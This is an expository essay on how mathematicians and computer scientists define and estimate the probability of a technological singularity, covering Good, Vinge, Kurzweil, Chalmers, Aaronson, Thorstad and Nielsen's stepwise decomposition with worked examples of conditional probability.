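# The Probability of a Technological Singularity: How Mathematicians and Computer Scientists Estimate It

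## The claim, and how to state it so that it can prove true or false

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point in history at which machines able to improve their own design far surpass human intelligence and transform the world. The singularity claim is that this will happen soon. People who expect it reason that designing machines takes intelligence, so a clever enough machine could build a cleverer one, which could build a cleverer one again. They expect the result to be a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in ability, which they call an intelligence explosion.

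Some mathematicians and computer scientists have asked how probable a technological singularity is, as they would for any other uncertain claim. Before they can give a number, they need a claim that will turn out true or false, and "the singularity is coming" is too vague for that. Much of the disagreement over the probability arises because people skip the step of defining the claim.

### Where the idea comes from

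The idea that machines might overtake people is about as old as the computer. In 1951, Alan Turing expected thinking machines to soon outstrip human powers (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The argument that machines would then keep improving far beyond us came from the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an intelligence explosion would follow. He guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would use vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess at the principles behind later ones, since machines would design those.

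In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) fills in a step that Good left implicit. If a machine is more intelligent than any human, it can design something better than the best machine humans can design. Since humans designed this machine, it can design something better than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor.

Good's argument implies that each machine will improve on its maker, but not by how much. If the first machine scores 100 on some scale and its successors score 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, with each gain half the previous one, the scores keep rising but never reach 120.

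*The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, made the idea seem urgent and its name famous. Vinge compared the coming change to the rise of humans. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran those experiments faster still would outpace us by a comparable margin. He listed four routes to such minds: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user becomes superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the defining feature of the singularity, because without it fast technical progress would only produce riches that nobody properly absorbed.

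In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, on a scale where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. The line curved upwards because speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He extended the pattern to technology in general and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He defines the singularity as the period when change becomes too fast for unaided humans to follow, though the growth rate stays finite throughout.

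In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether AI systems could improve themselves very quickly, or "go foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools in private until it can emerge and dominate most industries. He then gave a similar real case. Douglas Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, assembled a skilled team, and in 1968 showed an astonished audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson argued that good tools take thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, and he asked why a small team of AI minds should be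 an exception. Yudkowsky's answer relied on what he called recursivity, which is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. According to the essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected gradual change, similar to the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

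### Credence, prior and conditional probability

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose Maria's brother is about to take his driving test, and her credence that he will pass is 0.6. Then she hears that his last lesson went badly and lowers it to 0.4. The 0.6 was her prior, meaning the probability she held before the news. If she hears more news tomorrow, her prior for that update will be 0.4.

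A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. Maria thinks that if her brother passes his driving test, there is an even chance he will buy a car this year. In symbols, p(buys | passes) = 0.5, where the bar means "given that". Her credence that he passes is 0.4, and he won't buy a car without a licence, so her credence that he buys one should be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. It can't exceed her credence that he passes, because he will buy a car only if he passes.

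By the end of the month, everyone will agree on whether he passed. If Maria had instead given a probability of 0.4 to his "becoming a proper driver", she and a friend could have argued about the number for years without either having to concede.

### Turning the slogan into an event

Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity*, sets out to do for Vinge's idea roughly what the driving test does for Maria. Nielsen, known for work on quantum computing, restates it as a chain of events:

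- A: people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence, and quickly become far more intelligent than humans.
- C: this transforms the world so thoroughly that it becomes utterly unrecognizable, in what Vinge called the post-human era.

C requires B, and B requires A. This version is much better than the slogan because it separates three things a person might doubt and includes a date.

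It also narrows the claim by leaving out three of Vinge's four routes. If biologists produce superhuman people in 2080 and no computer ever matches an ordinary human, Vinge will have been right about the main thing, but A will still be false. A reader of Nielsen's essay suggested that software minds no cleverer than people might transform the world without any B, because they would be easy to copy and could run quickly. Nielsen agreed that such a world would be remarkable. It would not count as C, however, because C has to come about through B.

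Another reader pointed out in the comments that the phrase "utterly unrecognizable" in C has a very low probability if taken literally, because the continents would still be where they are. Nielsen conceded that the phrase was too vague and suggested using only "post-human era". That avoids the literal reading but doesn't supply a test that someone in 2110 could use to tell whether the era had begun.

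B is harder to repair, because nearly every word in it hides a choice.

The quantity that grows need not be intelligence. Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which machines think faster and faster, and notes that either could happen without the other. Vinge gives the example of a dog's mind run at very high speed, and doubts that a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds that recent models often track a third quantity, the computational efficiency of AI systems, or how much work they do with a given amount of computing. This avoids the difficulty of measuring intelligence, but it also means, as Ord says, that such models describe an explosion of efficiency or of labour. A probability taken from one of these models is therefore not a probability of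 B.

People who agree on which quantity to measure can still disagree about whether it is accelerating, because the answer depends on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess, where Elo ratings measure players' strength and a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. If programs gain 400 points every decade, their Elo ratings rise in a straight line, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, increasing tenfold every decade. The claim that "AI is improving at an accelerating rate" therefore cannot be checked until someone names the scale.

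"Rapidly" can also cover a wide range of speeds. Chalmers lets it mean "within decades". The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it takes months or years. David Thorstad, who discusses Bostrom's definitions in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), calculates that a thousandfold gain in intelligence would take almost 350 years at 2 percent growth a year, but 20 years if intelligence doubled every two years.

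The claim must also specify how long the growth lasts, or equivalently how far it goes. Advocates differ on the target. Thorstad cites two who require a machine a hundred to a thousand times beyond the human level, while Chalmers requires one as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Growth can be very fast for a while and still reach neither target. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a well-known 1960 model fitted to the accelerating curve, it became infinite in 2026. That year is nearly over, and in projections that Thorstad cites, population levels off at about 11 billion.

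The route matters as well. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates a software intelligence explosion, in which AI-driven improvements to software alone are enough, from one that also needs better chip designs and one that needs both better chip designs and better chip factories. A factory takes years, while new software can arrive in months, so someone who expects only the kind that needs factories should expect a slower B. In the strictest version of the software case, all the improvement has to come from better algorithms, while the stock of chips and the number of human researchers stay fixed.

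A forecast given as a number of years needs a starting date. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and he also named calendar years because he knew of Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the past thirty years. Nielsen wrote around 2010, so his hundred years end in about 2110, but he explicitly applies that limit only to A and to the chain as a whole. If a machine reached human ability in 2108 and the explosion came in 2112, A would be true but the singularity claim, on his terms, would be false.

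Chalmers qualifies his conclusion with the phrase "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, a loss of interest or deliberate prevention. This makes the claim conditional. A person who thinks a ban on AI research is quite likely could give Chalmers's version a probability of 0.9 and Nielsen's 0.4 without contradiction.

The claim also needs a way to judge whether the singularity has occurred. Kurzweil defines it partly by what contemporary humans can follow, so the verdict depends on which humans one asks. A fixed test avoids that problem but can measure too little. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a system can complete, based on how long they take a human. Ord points out that if this number went to infinity, it would show only that the system was perfectly reliable at the kind of computer work in the test. The system might still learn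 more slowly than a person or lack creativity. A judge therefore needs to choose, in advance, problems hard enough to measure ability above the human level.

### Three versions of B

Once all this is stipulated, B can become a claim people could bet on. Suppose an outside laboratory, chosen today, publishes each year how much computing it takes to train an AI system to a fixed score on a fixed set of tests, and that this amount fell to a third of its former level during 2026. Call a threefold fall "one year of progress". The laboratory also judges whether A has happened and who is doing the research. The figures are invented, and only their precision matters.

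| Version | What must happen by 31 December 2050 | One person's credence |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | After A, some twelve-month period brings at least two years of progress, with AI systems doing most of the research | 0.50 |
| Middle | After A, some twelve-month period brings at least ten years of progress, with AI systems doing most of the research | 0.20 |
| Strong | The middle version happens, and by the end of those twelve months one AI system solves nine in ten of a sealed set of problems that teams of leading specialists had failed to solve in a year | 0.05 |

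Ten years of progress means the computing needed falls threefold ten times in a row, for a total reduction by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The unit has to be defined carefully because a phrase like "ten times the usual progress" could mean either that or only a thirtyfold fall (ten times three).

Each version implies the one above it. A twelve-month period with ten years of progress contains two years of progress, and the strong version includes the middle one. So credences must not rise down the table. Dividing a credence by the one above it gives a conditional probability. This person's credence in the strong version, given the middle one, is 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or one in four.

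Someone who breaks the rule can end up with bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose a person assigns a probability of 0.20 to the middle version and 0.40 to the strong version, and will trade at those prices. They buy a ticket for 40 cents that pays them $1 if the strong version happens, and sell a ticket for 20 cents that requires them to pay $1 if the middle version happens. They are now down 20 cents. If the strong version happens, so does the middle one, and the two $1 payments cancel, leaving them with the 20-cent loss. They lose the same amount if neither version happens, and $1.20 if only the middle version does. The mistake is easy to make because the strong version is more detailed, and detail makes a story feel more likely.

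The rule depends on both versions having the same deadline. If the strong version's deadline is 2100 and the weak version's is 2050, the strong version no longer implies the weak one, because the events they describe could all happen in 2070. It would then be reasonable to give the strong version a higher probability than the weak one.

### Arguing about different events

Suppose one colleague gives "rapid self-improvement" a probability of 0.5, another gives it 0.05, and they spend an evening discussing the limits of neural networks. If the first means the weak version and the second means the strong one, they might both accept the table as it stands, and the tenfold gap between their estimates would not reflect a disagreement.

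Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people conflate three separate ideas under the word "Singularity". Kurzweil's school holds that technology follows smooth curves, so its arrival can be predicted with fair precision. Vinge's holds that nobody can predict what happens after smarter-than-human minds appear. Good's holds that improvements in intelligence lead to further improvements, producing a surge. The mild forms of these claims support each other, but the strong forms conflict, because a surge would break the smooth curve, and Vinge's school rules out predictions like a curve extended to 2099. A probability for "the Singularity" that does not distinguish these claims may be averaging over futures that cannot both occur.

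A small part of the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky was about the meaning of a word. Hanson posted a list of factors that affect how far one competitor pulls ahead of the rest, and framed it as a list about "friendliness". Yudkowsky objected that he used "friendliness" to mean the values a machine ends up acting on, and that a single dominant machine could be perfectly friendly by that definition. After Hanson reworded the sentence, Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and offered several more, though they still disagreed about many other things.

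Even careful philosophers can mean different things by "intelligence explosion," as Chalmers and Thorstad do. Suppose machine intelligence passes the human level and then doubles every two years for twenty years. If the resulting thousandfold gain counts as far beyond human, this satisfies Chalmers, who asked for the jump within decades. Thorstad uses the same rate to illustrate growth slower than most authors mean by the term. They also disagree about whether any such growth can last. A poll that asked both for "the probability of an intelligence explosion" would mix that disagreement with the difference in definition, and no evidence about AI could separate the two.

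"Recursive self-improvement", meaning AI systems helping to build better AI systems that then help more, is just as loose a term. Ord uses it to include cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon dwindle. In that sense it has already begun. As of December 2026, AI systems help write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them, and leading AI companies talk of handing over more and more of the work of designing their successors. Researchers can therefore begin to measure how fast the loop runs and how far it goes, which is the open part of B.

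## From "possible" to "probable"

Several well-known skeptics accept that a singularity is possible but doubt that it is likely. To keep the two claims separate, it helps to ask what kind of possibility an argument establishes, and how much that should change how likely anyone thinks a singularity is.

Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, and physically possible if no law of nature forbids it. It is practically possible if people could bring it about with the knowledge, money and time they will have. A crewed trip to another star is physically possible, but nobody could make one today. An event that passes any of these tests has a probability above zero, but the tests don't determine how far above.

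A reader of Nielsen's essay worried that his reasoning about poorly understood events would give respectable probabilities to "tea-cups in the sky", an allusion to Bertrand Russell's imaginary teapot in orbit. Nielsen replied that astronauts may carry personal items, so one of them might have taken a teacup round the Earth as a joke. He thought this very unlikely, but far more likely than one in a million. A teapot circling Saturn would have had to travel on one of the very few spacecraft sent there. Their designers left almost no spare weight, and the extra mass would have shown up whenever the craft adjusted its position. Nielsen thought this less likely than winning the lottery. Both objects are possible in all three senses, but their probabilities differ because of what we know about space missions.

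Learning that something is possible can still raise its probability, but only by a limited amount. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.8 that a machine could match a human mind, and 0.4 that one will do so by 2110. A proof that it is possible would raise the second credence to 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, because it rules out the 0.2 chance that no machine could. Further arguments that it is possible could not raise it more. A proof that it is impossible would instead lower the 0.4 to zero.

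### Chalmers's argument

Good went directly from what an ultraintelligent machine could design to the explosion that would "unquestionably" follow. Chalmers separates the steps. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one far beyond that, on his scale of humans and mice. In outline:

1. Unless a defeater intervenes, people will build AI before long.
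2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again barring defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, with the same proviso.
4. So, barring defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades.

Chalmers gives two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that a good enough emulation would be an AI. He thinks emulation is feasible mainly because a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as one likes. If that is right, emulation is physically possible, but the argument doesn't show when people will be able to do it. His claim that this will be "before long" rests on the looser observation that biologists keep learning more about how bodies work and show no sign of reaching a limit.

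His other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. But evolution took about a billion years, and a process a thousand times faster would still need a million. This argument, too, supports the claim that AI is possible much better than the claim that it will arrive within centuries.

Chalmers's definition of "defeater" produces a second shift, from "can" to "will". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, so if there are no defeaters, they will use it, more or less by definition. He doesn't let the term cover everything that might prevent a singularity, since the conclusion would then be almost empty, but he admits that the boundary is blurry. If AI turned out to cost more than anyone can pay, that might count as a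 defeater, leaving premise 1 true, or it might show that people never had the capacity, making premise 1 false. Chalmers says the difference hardly affects his purposes, but it does affect anyone who wants to assign a probability to the premise.

For premise 2, Chalmers asks whether the method that produces the first AI can easily be improved. Brain emulation might not be such a method, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Ordinary reproduction isn't one either, since doing it better doesn't produce cleverer children. Machine learning and artificial evolution look more promising, because researchers can improve the algorithm or run it for longer. An opponent could say that human intelligence happens to lie at a ceiling, or at the limit of what humans can create. Chalmers finds neither idea very plausible, though he can't rule them out. He is judging likelihood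 directly, and his judgement is reasonable, because a ceiling could lie in many places and it would be a coincidence if it were exactly at the top of the human range.

Premise 3 rests on his "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its maker, and AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, it takes 49 generations to reach AI++. If the gain instead halves with each generation, like the scores that never reach 120, the machines never reach AI++. Both patterns are possible, so the argument needs a reason to expect proportionate gains rather than shrinking ones.

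In 2010, Chalmers put his credence in human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one-half, though he didn't derive this number from the premises. He said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He had taken account of the long history of failed optimistic predictions in AI, many of which had not seemed unreasonable at the time.

### Aaronson's case for "far"

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) wrote *The Singularity Is Far* after reading Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, which puts the event at about 2045. He had no moral objection to a singularity, and he agreed that it is compatible with all known laws of physics and might even happen if humans survive long enough. But he thought that superintelligent AI and uploaded brains within a century were "not quite so likely as commonly supposed", and he wasn't convinced that the singularity would happen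 before 2300.

Aaronson's main reason came from his own field, complexity theory, where researchers often work with problems that they can state precisely but have no idea how to solve. The best known is P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Aaronson didn't spend his life on it because much easier questions would need answers first, and nobody could answer those either. He treated human-level AI the same way. When people asked him to estimate how long it would take, he had learned to hedge. Mathematicians did eventually prove Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture, but beforehand even the best of them couldn't say anything useful about how far away a proof was.

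That is a good reason to work on something else and to distrust a date like 2045, but it doesn't favor a late date over an early one. We could be far from a singularity or close to one without being able to tell.

Aaronson also attacked what he called the "argument from absence of counterarguments". People who expect brain uploading tend to say that nobody has found a reason why it wouldn't work. He replied that this argument gets weaker the further away the goal is, since there is more time to discover that it was the wrong goal. He couldn't name the discovery that would make uploading look silly, but he doubted that anyone could find a pre-1950 forecast of the twenty-first century that hadn't mostly become quaint. For the same reason, he had never taken it for granted that anyone could build a quantum computer. For example, if each decade carries a 5 percent chance of a discovery that ruins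 the plan, the plan has a 60 percent chance of surviving one century but only a 21 percent chance of surviving three. Aaronson's objection is therefore strongest against people who expect a singularity in the distant future, and has little force against someone who expects one in fifteen years.

Another reason was the Doomsday Argument. If every civilisation doubles in population each generation until it exhausts its planet and dies, slightly more than half of everyone who ever lives will belong to a final generation. A person who knows only that they are alive should therefore not be surprised to find the end close. Aaronson had read the rebuttals, and the rebuttals to those, and the argument still left him with "a certain check on futurian optimism". He added that clever people were already thinking about the singularity, so others had less need to, but that is a reason to work on other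 things and doesn't affect the probability.

Finally, he had done some AI research himself. At twelve he tried to write a program that would pass the Turing test, but he got stuck on getting it to understand questions. Later he programmed football-playing robots at Cornell and studied machine learning at Berkeley. He came away thinking that the field was making exciting progress but had an enormous distance to go. If forced to guess, he said, he would expect "many more centuries or millennia" of work, though he allowed for surprises. He strongly resisted only one part of the idea, that future minds would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs, because he thought the theory of computation counted against it.

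Aaronson's position was closer to Chalmers's than the title suggests. Someone who expects AI in 2350 agrees with Aaronson that it is far away, and perhaps also with Chalmers that it will arrive within centuries.

### The replies of 2008

Yudkowsky answered in a comment under Aaronson's post that progress that depends on research breakthroughs is very hard to time, and that he didn't think faster chips would help much with the timing of AI. But he argued that being unable to time something is different from knowing that it is far off. AI will feel very hard to anyone who doesn't know how to build it, and it is easy to mistake that feeling for information. He contrasted AI, which nobody knew how to build, with making a star from hydrogen, which astronomers understand well enough to be fairly sure that there is no clever shortcut. Powered flight looked fifty years off or impossible when it was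 a century away, and still did when it was five years away.

Yudkowsky is right about Aaronson's guess of centuries or millennia, which was a positive claim about timing based only on Aaronson's impression of the field. But Yudkowsky's point applies equally to confident early dates, as he acknowledged when he said such timing is hard to predict "one way or the other".

Another commenter, Michael Vassar, noticed that two of Aaronson's reasons are in tension. If distant goals usually turn out to be the wrong goals, we should rarely see people reach them through centuries of steady work. Vassar could think of only a few goals that people had achieved that way, and essentially none that had taken millennia. This counts against Aaronson's guess, but it doesn't show that AI is close, because the pattern is also consistent with people never achieving it.

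In *Aaronson on Singularity*, Hanson (2008) conceded that hand-coded AI looked very hard and far off, that AIs would be comprehensible, and that most economists expected modest, steady growth. He also agreed with Aaronson that it might be nicer to finish the Enlightenment first. But people can't choose the order of events, and he worried about being taken by surprise. He expected AI to come from brain emulation, probably within half a century or so, and thought this deserved more attention than Medicare's finances. He said that study can reduce ignorance about the subject, and that academics mostly avoided it because they thought it silly.

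Hanson's reply, unlike Yudkowsky's, included a specific route with a rough date. People can investigate a route, for example by checking how fast brain scanning is improving, but it can also be wrong. The language models that later changed Aaronson's mind were neither hand-coded programs nor emulated brains.

### Where the burden of proof lies

In *On being wrong about AI* (December 2023), Aaronson said that he had been wrong in a 2009 podcast that critics had been circulating. He had told Yudkowsky that he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but that his uncertainty about the timing was "in the exponent" and it might well take thousands of years. At the time, he thought this was about as uncertain as a person could be. He later decided that he had placed the burden of proof only on people who predicted a dramatic change, not on those who predicted none. He said most of the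 world made the same mistake about COVID in early 2020.

Suppose uncertainty in the exponent means giving equal probability to a wait of 1 to 10 years, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and 1,000 to 10,000. Half of the probability then falls within a century, and a quarter within ten years. Someone who held that view in 2009 could truthfully have said both "it may take thousands of years" and "there is a one-in-four chance of it by 2019". Aaronson's mistake was to say only the first and act as though it were his whole view.

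Aaronson offered some fairly good excuses. Hardly anyone foresaw what neural networks would do after about 2012. Yudkowsky hadn't expected their progress to come from making them larger, and Kurzweil, who came closest, gave dates so precise that it was hard to believe he had a sound method. Even with hindsight, Aaronson knew of no principle that would have led him to predict this. In 2014 he had thought that training a program on all the text on the internet ought to produce a far better chatbot, but he assumed that the experts had a good reason for not trying. When he saw the evidence during the pandemic, he quickly changed his mind and took a job at OpenAI.

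Some experts had thought they had theoretical grounds for doubt. In the comments under Aaronson's retraction, Misha Belkin recalled that around 2010 people believed they understood the theory of machine learning reasonably well, and that it seemed to rule out such progress by any method in the foreseeable future. They had overestimated both their theory and the complexity of human intelligence.

Aaronson's lesson is that radical ignorance doesn't justify assuming, in practice, that things will stay roughly as they are. He didn't conclude that we should presume change instead, and said he still didn't know whether language models would soon plateau. His lesson applies most directly to Nielsen's event A, the arrival of human-level machines, which he had thought might take millennia. Its implications for event B, the explosion that is supposed to follow, are less clear.

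### Does an intelligence explosion need extraordinary evidence?

Thorstad grants A for the sake of argument but objects to the growth. He says that an explosion carrying machines as far beyond us as we are beyond mice is an extraordinary claim, meaning one with a low prior, so it needs extraordinary evidence. It isn't enough to show that such growth is physically possible, that the evidence fails to rule it out, or that a few considerations point towards it. Until its advocates do better, he thinks people should have low credence in it. He wrote "very low credence" in his 2022 working paper but dropped the "very" in the 2024 journal article.

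The size of the prior makes a large difference. Suppose two people see evidence that is ten times as probable if an explosion is coming as it is if one isn't. The person who started at 0.20 should move to 0.71, and the person who started at 0.01 should move to only 0.09. When they argue about who has the burden of proof, they are arguing about which starting point is right, so the dispute depends on Thorstad's grounds for a low one. He has four, apart from the principle itself.

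Thorstad begins with research, which tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Chips kept improving at the rate described by Moore's law between 1971 and 2014, but only because the industry hugely increased staff and spending to offset an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity. He argues that AI researchers won't escape this, because the problems themselves are hard, no matter who works on them.

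The standard reply is that, even if all of that is true, the number of researchers would grow too. A commenter on Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper noted that standard economic models predict ever-faster growth even when ideas get harder to find, provided that AI can do most kinds of work and that more output can buy more AI workers. Whether progress speeds up depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose each doubling of AI ability takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, but also doubles the effective number of AI researchers. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the second takes nine and the third less than seven. If each doubling needs three times as much research, the second takes eighteen months and progress slows down. Someone defending the paper in the same thread agreed that diminishing returns were not decisive, and said that Thorstad had offered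 them as one of five reasons for doubt.

It may also be wrong to count AI researchers as if they were people. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) defend the singularity hypothesis with a model in which research effort rises in proportion to the number of AI researchers. A commenter objected that identical copies don't bring new ideas and training, as new hires do. One author replied that copies can retrain and develop new ideas, while a company that keeps hiring humans has to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The author was therefore confident that research effort would rise roughly in proportion to the number of copies. The commenter accepted this for the first few copies, but thought that a company staffed entirely by copies of one engineer would share all of that engineer's blind spots. The performance of very large numbers of copies, on which an explosion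 depends, remains in dispute.

Thorstad's next objection concerns bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can go arbitrarily fast and the remaining tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process can never run more than ten times faster. The arithmetic is sound, but a tenfold limit would still leave plenty of room for two years of progress in twelve months, though it would effectively rule out ten years of progress in that time. People who think the limit is higher say that the parts of AI research can stand in for one another. One commenter under Harris's summary pointed out that when data runs short, researchers can look for algorithms that need less of it, or use computing power to generate more. That is plausible for data, but it is harder to see what could stand in for an experiment that takes three months to run.

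Physical limits are another obstacle. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing more of them together creates too much heat, and new chip factories cost billions. These constraints matter much more for an intelligence explosion that needs better chips than for one driven by software alone. Chalmers agrees that physics will eventually stop the process, but thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the limit. If he is right, machines could far surpass humans before the physical limits Thorstad describes stop their growth.

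Thorstad's last argument is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This is the weakest of his four arguments, because whether gains look linear depends on the scale, as the chess ratings showed. Ord finds that the choice of measure often affects whether growth counts as faster than exponential, but has much less effect on whether it is heading for a vertical asymptote, a date by which it would pass every finite level. Thorstad's comparison is still a fair reason not to infer intelligence directly from hardware growth.

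Thorstad is more convincing when he examines the arguments for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers defends the thesis with one example. He says the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad calls this evidence local rather than global, because it comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, and the thesis has to hold at every later stage too. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Both criticisms seem correct.

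In Nick Bostrom's more detailed model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort put into it divided by the difficulty of improving it. If effort rises in proportion to the machine's intelligence, *I*, and difficulty stays constant, the rate is proportional to *I* and growth is exponential. If difficulty also falls as 1/*I*, the rate is proportional to *I*², and the curve has a vertical asymptote. To support the assumption of falling difficulty, Bostrom supposed that computers had doubled in capacity every eighteen months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, as the eighteen-fold figure shows. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight might be enough to produce superintelligence. Thorstad agrees that this is possible but asks for evidence that would take it "from bare possibility to scientific plausibility", and there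 was none.

The complaint about local evidence applies to sceptics too. Ord shows that faster growth over one stretch can make up for slower growth over another, so local measurements can't confirm an explosion or rule one out without strong assumptions about the shape of the whole curve. He would still count a measurement of self-reinforcing progress as some evidence for an explosion, and a measurement of dwindling progress as some evidence against it. The fall in drug discovery and the rising cost of better chips are also local measurements, and drug discovery isn't a measurement of AI.

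Thorstad mostly avoids the mistake that Aaronson confessed to. Aaronson had treated the lack of a reliable trend as a reason to act as if nothing would change, whereas Thorstad gives evidence about how research normally goes. Low credence in a thousandfold explosion is also compatible with large changes, such as AI taking over most office work or progress running at three times its present speed for a decade.

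His case still has two weak points. First, it may count the same evidence twice. If an explosion has a low prior because research gets harder and bottlenecks are common, he can't use those facts again to lower the result. Second, he doesn't say what evidence would satisfy him. A commenter under Harris's summary asked what would convince him, short of the explosion itself. If nobody could meet his burden of proof in advance, the sceptic couldn't be shown wrong until an explosion happened.

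Some defenders have responded by arguing for a weaker claim. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish a weak singularity hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version has much better arguments behind it and is nearly as worrying for AI safety, though they also offer empirical evidence for the strong one. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but treats a rapid, dangerous improvement as credible. In a 2025 episode of the podcast Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad called the weak version an entirely different claim and suspected people of using the word "weak" to back away from what they had said before. He is right that it is a different claim, and evidence for it shouldn't raise anyone's credence in the strong version by much. But whether the weak version is a retreat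 doesn't matter for working out what is likely to happen.

### Refusing to give a number

Some people think all these numbers are a mistake. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the chances are known, from uncertainty, where they aren't. A roulette wheel involves risk, but a new kind of technology may involve what economists now call Knightian uncertainty, with no stable record to count and no agreed list of outcomes. A commenter under Aaronson's retraction described the future of AI in these terms and said nobody could usefully assign it a probability.

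The probability assigned to a singularity depends on how the outcomes are listed. Someone who knows nothing might divide the future into "singularity" and "no singularity" and give each a probability of one-half. But they might instead list four outcomes: no acceleration, weak acceleration, moderate acceleration, and strong acceleration that leaves human experts behind. The last would then get a probability of one-quarter, even though they had learned nothing new, so ignorance alone can't determine which number to use. The calculation about Aaronson's exponent has the same problem. If the longest conceivable wait is a million years instead of ten thousand, the chance of AI within a century falls from one-half to one-third.

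Nielsen's readers raised similar doubts. One called it silly to calculate with intelligence when nobody can define or measure it. That objection is fair when a claim is vague, but much weaker when the claim is about an outside laboratory's published scores. Another reader thought an honest range for the probability of a singularity would run from 0.0001 percent to 99 percent, but then called the probability of one within twenty years "high".

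Nielsen wrote his essay partly because intelligent people kept telling him with utter certainty that the singularity was nonsense. He argues that anyone who asserts a very low probability implicitly claims to understand a good deal about why the event won't happen. Calling the singularity nonsense amounts to giving it a very low probability, so people who do this should be able to explain why it won't happen as well as Nielsen explained the missing teapot. People who are certain that the singularity is coming should be able to explain their confidence equally well.

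This answer works against the scoffer, but not against someone who sincerely declines to judge. In 2023, Aaronson thought it might be wisest to admit that he was no forecaster and consistently refuse to make predictions, instead of letting people talk him into ones he would later regret. Refusing consistently is difficult because practical plans can imply a forecast. A government that plans its pensions to 2070 without allowing for machines that do most of the work has acted as if the probability were low, even if its ministers say it is uncertain.

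Someone who takes Knight seriously can still give an estimate by stating a range. Suppose their credence in the middle version lies between 0.02 and 0.50, and they are offered a ticket that pays $1 if it comes true. They will buy it at one cent and sell it at sixty, and at any price between 2 and 50 cents they can reasonably decline to do either. The range is more honest than a single figure like 0.17, but they now have to defend two numbers instead of one, and they still have to explain why the probability isn't lower than 0.02.

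## Breaking the claim into steps and giving each a number

Nielsen also arrived at a range, and he built it from parts. In January 2011 he gave one probability to A, human-level machines within a hundred years. He gave another to B, rapid self-improvement, on the assumption that A has happened, and a third to C, the post-human era, on the assumption that B has happened. Then he multiplied them:

p(C) = p(C|B) × p(B|A) × p(A)

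This is the sum about Maria's brother and the car with one more step. It holds because C requires B and B requires A.
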